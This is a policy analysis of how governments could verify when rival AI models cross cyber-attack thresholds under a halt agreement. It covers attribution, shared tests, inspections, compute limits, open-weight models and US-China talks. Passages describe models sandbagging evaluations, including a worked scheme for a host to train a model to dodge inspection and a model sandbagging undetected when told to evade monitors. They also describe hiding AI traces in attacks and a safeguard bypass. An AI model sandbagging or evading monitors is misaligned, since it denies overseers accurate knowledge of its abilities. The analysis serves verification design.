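A government that joins a halt agreement needs a way to tell when a rival's model reaches the threshold. The most obvious evidence would be attacks on its own companies and ministries. But a halt rule depends on who trained the model used in an attack, and investigators can usually say less about that than about who carried out the attack. The attacker and the developer may be in different countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator, apparently working for Russian state espionage, who used the company's American models against Ukrainian and European governments. Even a fully solved case may therefore show only which models the attacker could obtain.

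### Novice uplift in the crime figures

Novice uplift should lead to more crime by people who could not have committed it before, but crime figures are a poor measure of even total crime. Anterola and colleagues note that victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, a small fraction of the estimated worldwide losses of roughly $500 billion a year. The extra harm they attribute to one AI model would be a serious problem, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in the worldwide estimate. A foreign government could miss a rise of that size, or mistake an increase in reporting for a rise in crime.

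The figures also rarely record whether the attacker used AI. Investigators used to learn something about attackers from their skill, since beginners make mistakes that professionals don't, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation. In one of its cases, a political activist with stolen access keys kept up a campaign against several victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In its study of banned accounts, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out by how they organised the AI's work.

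Anthropic could see this because it had the users' requests. A foreign government sees only the results of the attack, and from those a beginner with good AI help may look like an expert. If AI began enabling novices to carry out attacks, the government could easily mistake their attacks for increased activity by professional criminals.

Even the AI company can be misled about who is using its model. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

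### Expert-level discovery and the zero-day of May 2026

A surge of patches and published vulnerabilities might reveal a model that finds flaws as well as elite researchers do. But a surge doesn't show whose model found the flaws, and a state that wants to hide the ability can keep its finds secret. In December 2026, the public learned only through announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

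If a state uses a secret flaw in an attack, the victim may recover the exploit. Investigators then have to work out whether a person or a model made it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first case in which the group concluded that a model had helped real attackers develop a zero-day exploit. Criminals were planning a mass attack on a popular system administration tool, using a script that bypassed its two-factor authentication.

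The script was full of explanatory comments like those in tutorials, and it had detailed help menus and a severity score that a model had apparently invented. A model could also plausibly have found the flaw. A programmer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own security rule, and ordinary scanners tend to miss such contradictions because they look for crashes and unsafe inputs. Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used AI. It did not believe the model was its own Gemini, and did not name another.

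This is convincing evidence that AI was involved, but the method would work badly against a careful state. An attacker can delete the comments in a few minutes or tell the model not to write them. A human programmer could also add them to make the code look AI-written. The criminals were not especially careful, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that their own errors probably interfered with the exploit. The exploit also required a valid password. The case therefore doesn't show that any model had matched elite researchers.

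Google sometimes has better evidence, because attackers use its models. It saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. A state that ran its own model on its own computers would leave no such record with a foreign company.

### Autonomous attack and the speed of an intrusion

A high rate of requests is a weak sign of AI, because a simple script can send hundreds a second and attackers have used automatic scanners for decades. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the AI made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several per second. The company says human hackers could not have matched that pace, but this is true only of hackers working by hand. A better sign of AI is a long series of sensible reactions to unexpected obstacles, each faster than a person could have read the screen.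 Victims can see this only if they keep detailed logs.

An attack's total duration is less informative. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reports a theft that took less than six hours. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A skilled team with good scripts might have carried out either theft as quickly.

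In November 2026, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack, using an AI system called exploit_agent (Otto, 2026). Such tools are faster but less stealthy, so they leave plenty of evidence for investigators.

An attacker who cares about secrecy can slow the attack down. Suppose an intrusion takes 5,000 requests. At five per second it lasts about 17 minutes, and at one every 30 seconds about 42 hours. The slower attack looks much more like human work, and a state loses little by waiting two days because it can run many attacks at once. Attackers can also hide other traces. The Russian-speaking operator's agents checked whether security products had detected his malware, then rebuilt it until those products no longer detected it.

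Reports of attacks also arrive late. In its September report, Anthropic covered cases going back to December 2025 and found no hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. A government relying on those cases would have judged frontier capabilities by how people had used weaker models.

The table compares the main signs. The delays are rough estimates.

| Level and sign | Delay | False alarms | How easily a state can hide it |
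|---|---|---|---|
| Novice uplift: more crime, or more first-time offenders | A year or more for good figures | Common, because reporting changes and professionals also use AI | Easily, by not releasing the model |
| Expert-level discovery: a surge of patches and published flaws | Weeks to months | Common, because another country's model may have found the flaws | Very easily, by keeping the flaws secret |
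| Expert-level discovery: attacks with zero-days | Months or years, until a victim finds the exploit | Fairly common, because human experts also find zero-days | Easily, by waiting to use them and removing signs of AI |
| Autonomous attack: very fast reactions in an intrusion | Hours to months, depending on the victim's logs | Common if investigators look only at speed | Easily, by slowing the model down |
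| Autonomous attack: the AI company's own records | Days to months | Rare about the use of AI, more common about the user's identity | Easily, by running its own model |

None of these signs would be enough to start a halt, but they could justify an inspection, which can require less proof.

### Released and unreleased models

A rival can learn much more about a model that is on sale, because it can test the model directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes tests of 13 models. Five came from American companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. British and American government testers have also examined China's Kimi K3.

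But testing a model as an ordinary customer can badly understate its ability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did nearly all of OpenAI's exploit tasks for vetted defenders but hardly any for ordinary users. A Chinese laboratory with an ordinary account would have learned very little about Astra's ability, though a lot about OpenAI's safeguards. Open-weight models are easier to judge because a tester can remove the refusals first.

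A rival state can learn about an unreleased model only from the developer's announcements, spies or leaks. Unreleased models matter most for a halt because a model acquires its abilities in training, often months before anyone can buy it. OpenAI chose to tell the public in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, but a government laboratory building a model for its own hackers would have no reason to do the same. An agreement enforced only through outside observation would therefore favour secretive developers, because a company that sold its model might trigger a halt while a military programme with a better model continued.

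### The American executive order of June 2026

The United States has set up a way for its own government to see some of these models early. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its original text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American systems, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

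Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still training meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Early access is meant to help these partners strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

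The order sets a cyber threshold but does not require a halt to training. Designating a model as covered leads to early access and preparation, and its developer may go on to train a stronger one. Because the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, a model that a company keeps for its own use might never go through the process unless the company volunteers it.

The agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that American allies were among those waiting for details. Fortune (2026) says the companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to the arrangement. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

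Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published test would soon end up in training data and attackers might learn from a precise threshold which skills the NSA finds hardest to defend against. But the secrecy makes the process nearly useless for reassuring a rival. If Washington told Beijing that no American model had crossed the threshold, Chinese officials would not know what the threshold was, how the NSA had tested for it or which companies had submitted models. They would also remember that the NSA built EternalBlue, the exploit used in WannaCry and NotPetya, and might suspect the agency of wanting the strongest models for itself.

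The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects to this arrangement, because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on money from AI developers. This would probably improve the tests, but it wouldn't do much to persuade China, because the centres work for the American government and cleared officials would still make the final decision.

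The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which the government and companies look for software flaws and coordinate patches. A rival could watch those patches to estimate how fast American models find flaws, but it would see only the flaws someone chose to fix.

### How far evaluators already measure alike

Chinese and Western evaluators already divide the problem in similar ways. Citing Google, the Shanghai report separates "uplift", in which AI makes human attackers more effective, from "autonomy", in which AI carries out an attack from reconnaissance to final goal. To test autonomy, the laboratory expanded its own test, PACEbench, to 32 simulated environments. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University compared their cyber range directly with The Last Ones, the British AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company.

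The tests are less similar for uplift. The Shanghai laboratory measured it by giving AI agents capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, with no human participants. RAND's trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't. An agent that solves a challenge alone has the skill, but a beginner might still fail to get the same result from it, and an expert might not need it. Two governments could therefore both report "no novice uplift" and mean different things.

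The Shanghai agents solved easy and medium challenges quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they seldom recovered from their mistakes. Western testers were finding much the same at about that time. But the laboratory finished its tests in January 2026, before the first models to complete a whole simulated intrusion appeared.

This common ground is useful because negotiators wouldn't have to invent the categories, but it is evidence only about researchers. A Chinese laboratory's choice of test doesn't commit the Chinese government to a threshold, and the NSA may be using quite different tests from the ones American researchers publish.

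### A shared test

Negotiators could start with a test that both sides run under the same rules. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for companies, with a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring it, because outsiders can't check the companies' internal tests.

Fudan's range shows what the rules might cover. Its software runs different AI agents with the same prompts and the same limit on steps, and resets the targets between runs. It then checks whether the attack worked, without relying on the agent's report. Both the range and the software are public, so anyone can repeat the tests. But a developer can also train a model on the tests, either to score well or to learn which tasks to fail, so a treaty would need a private version that neither side had seen.

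The main secret at risk is a real vulnerability. During the Fudan tests, the AI systems found flaws that the researchers hadn't planned for, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a program for generating images. If American and Chinese officials watched such a test together, both governments could learn of a new flaw to use in attacks. This is a strong reason to prefer a simulated network with flaws made for the purpose. Such a network suits tests of autonomous attack better than tests of expert-level discovery, because a convincing test of discovery almost has to use real, current software.

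A state that ran the test on its own could easily do badly on purpose. It could submit last year's model, leave refusals on, or use poor scaffolding. Fixed rules would prevent poor scaffolding and make refusals easy to spot, but they can't show that the state submitted its best model.

### Exchanging results between national institutes

Each country's testing institute could instead examine that country's companies and exchange results with the other institutes. Companies give their own government access that they would refuse a rival state. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the testing institute CAISI, says developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

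Exchanging test results would reveal less than a joint test. But a rival could still tell roughly how strong a country's best hacking model is from a score alone, and could learn which defences the model can defeat from a detailed report.

Each institute works for a government with a reason to report low scores. An institute could run too few attempts or stop them early, and the other side would see only the final score. The institutes could reduce this problem by swapping sealed sets of tasks, so that neither could prepare a model for them. They could also require full logs of every run, but logs of a successful attack are instructions for an attack, so a government might reasonably refuse to send them.

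### Inspectors who see scores but not weights

Under the strictest arrangement, foreign inspectors would bring their own test to the developer's building, connect it to the model, watch the runs and take away the scores. They would never copy the *weights*, the parameters that make up the model and that a thief would most want.

Inspectors would still get some indication of the model's size and hardware from the speed of its answers, and they would learn from the logs how the developer's tools work. The host would also learn from the test which attacks the inspectors' government takes seriously.

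The host could train the model to underperform deliberately. Under the rule suggested earlier, a model crosses the threshold if it completes an attack in at least 8 of 10 runs. A model with a true success rate of 95 percent would almost always cross it. If the host trained that model to abandon three runs in ten at random, its success rate would fall to about 67 percent. It would then stay below the threshold in roughly 70 percent of inspections, and inspectors would see what looked like the ordinary failures of a fairly good model.

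The model might also hold back without instruction from the host. The Shanghai report tests separately for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse in an evaluation, often to avoid more oversight. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to evade its monitors.

Inspectors could look for signs that a model is hiding a skill, such as failing easy steps but succeeding at hard ones. They could also ask the host to tune the model briefly on hacking tasks while they watched, since a model that is hiding a skill should recover it much faster than another model could learn it from scratch. Recording a digital fingerprint of the weights would let them verify later whether a model in use was the one they had tested.

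A model's fingerprint can't prove that the host has no better model in another building. To check for one, inspectors would need the right to choose at random among all the models a developer had saved, and to visit any large computing site. That is far more access than either government has offered.

### Computing as a stand-in for capability

Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a file. A treaty could therefore limit computing rather than hacking ability, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes with its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations per training run.

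A rival could detect a large breach more easily than a small one. An H100 chip does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, 1,000 chips would need about five weeks to reach the ceiling. They would draw roughly a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary building, so a foreign observer might well miss them. A run a thousand times larger would need a million chips and about a gigawatt of power to finish in the same five weeks, and a rival should be able to detect that from satellite images and electricity records.

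Inspecting computing sites would expose how many chips a country has, where they are, and perhaps what military work some of them are used for. A state could understate how much computing a training run used by splitting the run among several sites or by labelling it as ordinary customer use.

The larger weakness is that the amount of computing used in training doesn't show how well a model can hack. A huge training run might produce a model with little ability to attack, while a much smaller one could make a finished model better at hacking. Computing records are therefore poor evidence that a model has reached any of the three levels. They are better suited to checking that large-scale training has stopped after a test has triggered the halt, because an inspector then has to establish only whether the chips are training a model.

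## Whether rival powers share an interest in stopping the spread of elite capability

A shared test is useful only if both sides want an agreement. The United States and China might want one because both already have elite hackers. A model as good as those hackers would help their agencies somewhat, but it would do far more for a small state with few hackers or a gang with none. If such models spread, both countries would face many new attackers able to attack their banks, ministries and power companies, and their agencies would lose part of their advantage. So both should want to keep the ability rare, even while they use it against each other.

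George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping might discuss at their September summit how to keep people outside governments from using AI to attack financial systems or critical infrastructure. He said neither the United States nor China wants to see such attacks (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

Nuclear weapons are a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race, but both backed a treaty to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. The treaty didn't stop either of them from building more bombs. Rivals that share an interest in preventing a technology's spread can therefore agree to ban passing it on without agreeing to stop developing it.

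### What each power would gain and lose

The effect of a halt on each country depends on whether the country that is behind is allowed to catch up. If the halt bans only models stronger than the one that triggered it, Chinese developers can keep training until they match the best American model, and the American lead disappears. If it bans all training above the threshold, the United States keeps whatever it has already trained and China has to stay below it. The United States would presumably prefer the stricter ban and China the looser one. The table assumes the looser ban, because a halt threshold stops only the training of more capable models.

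| Level of the halt | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Novice uplift | Gains some protection from crime; loses its lead and the next generation of models | Gains the same protection and time to catch up; loses the chance to overtake |
| Expert-level discovery | Gains by keeping zero-days scarce; loses better tools for repairing its own software, and eventually its lead | Gains by keeping zero-days scarce, and may match American models; loses the same better tools |
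| Autonomous end-to-end attack | Gains protection from mass attacks by weaker states; loses the extra operations its agencies could run with better models | Much the same, but with more room to improve its own models before they reach the limit |

The rival powers' interests are closest on expert-level discovery. Both governments benefit when few others can find zero-days, and an agency that keeps a zero-day secret loses it if someone else finds and reports it. Novice uplift hardly affects that advantage. It worsens crime in both countries, but a halt at that threshold would have to begin immediately, and protecting small firms from ransomware is a weak reason for either power to give up better AI.

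Autonomous attack gives the two countries mixed incentives. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, they control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, so they could run more attacks than anybody else. But a small state could afford many attempts too. The study cites a March 2026 estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, so £1 million would buy about 15,000 attempts. No public model had finished the simulation at the time, although the best had completed more than half of it.

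Even permission to catch up might not satisfy Beijing, because China would still need the chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept its chip export controls out of the September talks. Forlini found that people in China had seen calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead.

### How far open models trail closed ones

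The shared interest is urgent only if elite capability is spreading. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 well behind the best closed models. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target for any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20.

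K3 did better on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had finished it in six or seven out of ten.

The gap may be smaller for a criminal than these scores suggest, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer has to get past those safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards were no obstacle. If a stronger model usually refuses, a criminal may well get more from a weaker one that always helps.

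Estimates of the lag depend on the skill tested. AISI reported the first complete run of The Last Ones in April, so by that measure K3 was about three months behind. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve any of the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Closed models first did so in early 2026, which suggests a lag of roughly half a year. K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products.

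There may be hardly any lag in finding flaws without exploiting them. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 32 to 37 percent. The score combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

Three months is probably near the low end for whole attacks, because a first success is weak evidence of reliability. A model that finishes one of ten runs could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. K3's average of 17 steps is better evidence, and it shows that the model usually stopped about halfway.

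### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as that training grew, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

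Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and it measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results, including results for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

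| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and an attacker may be able to make up for that by trying more often. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts with the released model would succeed more often than three with the uncut version. Real tasks differ in difficulty, though, and extra attempts don't help with a task the model can't do at all. Anyone with the weights could also train the model on the kind of material Moonshot took out.

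Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Because this limit is relative, it allows open models to improve as fast as closed ones, a few months behind.

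Still, this is useful evidence for the shared-interest argument, because a Chinese developer gave up some performance to slow the spread of hacking ability and published figures showing how much it lost. But one company's restraint does little while a rival offers a model that is slightly better at hacking for free. The attackers who run ARTEX already favour models from DeepSeek's Flash family.

### Where the interests diverge

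Some governments would rather have capable criminals who attack foreigners, contrary to the argument's assumption that governments want criminals to be weak. The American government blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware attack. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking for China's security services, sometimes on the company's own initiative in the hope of selling them the results. A government that relies on such contractors might agree to keep elite tools from other countries' hackers but not from its own.

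Open models also serve national strategy. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, describes Beijing as torn between spreading Chinese models worldwide and worrying about what the stronger ones can do. Moonshot argues that openness also helps security because more organisations can use the models to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

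Two rival powers might both publish strong AI models even though each would prefer that neither did. Suppose, as an invented example, that publishing a model earns its home country 3 units in sales and influence but does 2 units of harm to each power, including the publisher. If neither publishes, both score 0. If only one does, it scores 1 and the other scores −2. If both do, each scores −1. Whatever the other does, each country scores higher by publishing. An agreement could solve this problem, but good intentions on each side probably wouldn't.

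Smaller states object for a different reason. They need elite AI to defend themselves, so they see a rule that keeps it in two countries as a threat. In June 2026 the United States showed that they could lose access, when its Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it disabled the models for everyone. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Anthropic restored the more widely used model on 1 July.

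*Sovereign by necessity* compares AI controls with US control of GPS. Europe, Russia and China paid for their own satellite navigation systems because Washington might deny them access to GPS. A similar reaction to AI controls would leave more countries with advanced models, although few could afford to train them at the leaders' pace. Most would use open-weight models as a fallback. Limiting open weights would remove that fallback, so those states would probably want guaranteed access to defensive tools in return.

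### Limits on release or a halt on training

The great powers share an interest in keeping elite ability away from others. A halt on training is an indirect way to do that. Developers who are behind can keep going until they match the model that triggered the halt. If open-weight models lag the frontier by about as much as they did in 2026, one might catch up within about half a year, and anybody could then download the ability the halt was supposed to contain. A halt also does not recall the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro, which are already public.

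Limits on releasing models deal with spread directly. They are easier to accept than a training halt because both powers keep their own best models, and in one respect they are easier to check, because a published model is visible to everyone. But a published model cannot be recalled, so an agreement would have to deter the first breach.

Both governments have begun to restrict access on their own. The American order of June reportedly came after someone found a way around a model's safeguards, which exposed the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. In October China published a draft list that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

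The Chinese draft has a large exception. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, notes that the draft leaves out technologies already made public through open source or published papers. This might exempt the models that spread most easily, depending largely on whether Beijing treats the first publication of a model's weights as an export. The draft was still open for comment in late October.

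Controls on software have a poor record. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code, and Washington dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Training a frontier model takes far more money and hardware than writing encryption software, so two governments with most of the world's computing power have a better chance of limiting the spread of these models, at least until someone publishes or steals the weights.

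A training halt would help because a model that nobody trains can't leak, and because Moonshot's relative limit would become a fixed one if the frontier stopped advancing. But if limits on release worked well, neither power would have much reason to accept a halt too. Each would have a stronger model than its smaller enemies could get, and would still want one stronger than its main rival's. The case for a halt therefore has to rest mostly on other dangers, such as attacks that models launch without being asked or a war between the great powers.

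### The September calls for a slower pace

The strongest public calls for restraint came from people who build the models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said in mid-September 2026 that AI development should slow down. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the threat to humanity.

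Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release for cyber and biological risks, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing this development from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

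The pre-release tests come closest to a cyber threshold, but Amodei's ranking doesn't specify how much hacking ability would be too much or what should happen to a model that had that much. The speed limit concerns self-improvement, so a model could reach any of the three levels of hacking ability without breaking the limit.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government liked the idea. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day China's Foreign Ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Amodei's support for continued limits on chip sales to China is unlikely to have made Beijing more receptive. Brosi Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei's letter was an attempt to keep a "vanishing market lead". That criticism has some merit, since a slowdown could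 protect Anthropic's position, but Anthropic would also have to slow down.

### The incident channel and the talks

Officials were more willing to discuss accidents. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents. The summit later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House did announce a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

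On 10 November, Bessent said that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

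Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

An incident channel needs its own threshold, because the two sides have to know which events justify a call. Setting one could be useful practice for a halt agreement, but a halt threshold has to be based on what a model could do, whereas an alert responds to something it has already done. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that the two countries still lacked basic agreement on which models to test and how.

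### Human control of consequential cyberattacks

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the most specific proposals, which come from two scholars in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

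These proposals restrict the use of autonomous attack but not the capability. Under Sisson's rule, an officer could order an attack on a power grid and a model could carry out every step by itself. That would count as an autonomous end-to-end attack, because a person supplied only the goal. Both countries could follow the rule and still train better models for such attacks.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline, because one country's automatic defences might respond to suspicious activity in a way the other takes for an attack. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University and others doubt that the existing crisis line works. Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and she says China's leaders may take days to agree on a response. A model can finish an intrusion in hours. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

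| Measure or proposal (2026) | What it covers | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| American order on Anthropic's models, June | Foreign access to two models | Expert-level discovery |
| Amodei's proposals, September | Dangerous uses, tests before release, the pace of self-improvement | None specified |
| Sisson's and Jiang's proposals, September | Human control over attacks on nuclear command, and protection of vital services | Autonomous attack, but only its use |
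| US–China channel and dialogue, September to November | Warnings of incidents, and talks on testing and oversight | None specified |
| China's draft export list, October | Malware generation and tools that find flaws | Expert-level discovery, and novice uplift where beginners would use the tools |
| Understanding that Bessent described, November | Human involvement in military decisions | Autonomous attack, but only its military use |

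The two countries' interests are closest on expert-level discovery, but each has addressed it only in its own rules. A joint rule would be awkward to negotiate because both countries' agencies want zero-days for their own operations. To agree on which discoveries are too dangerous to spread, officials would have to discuss what their own hackers can already do.
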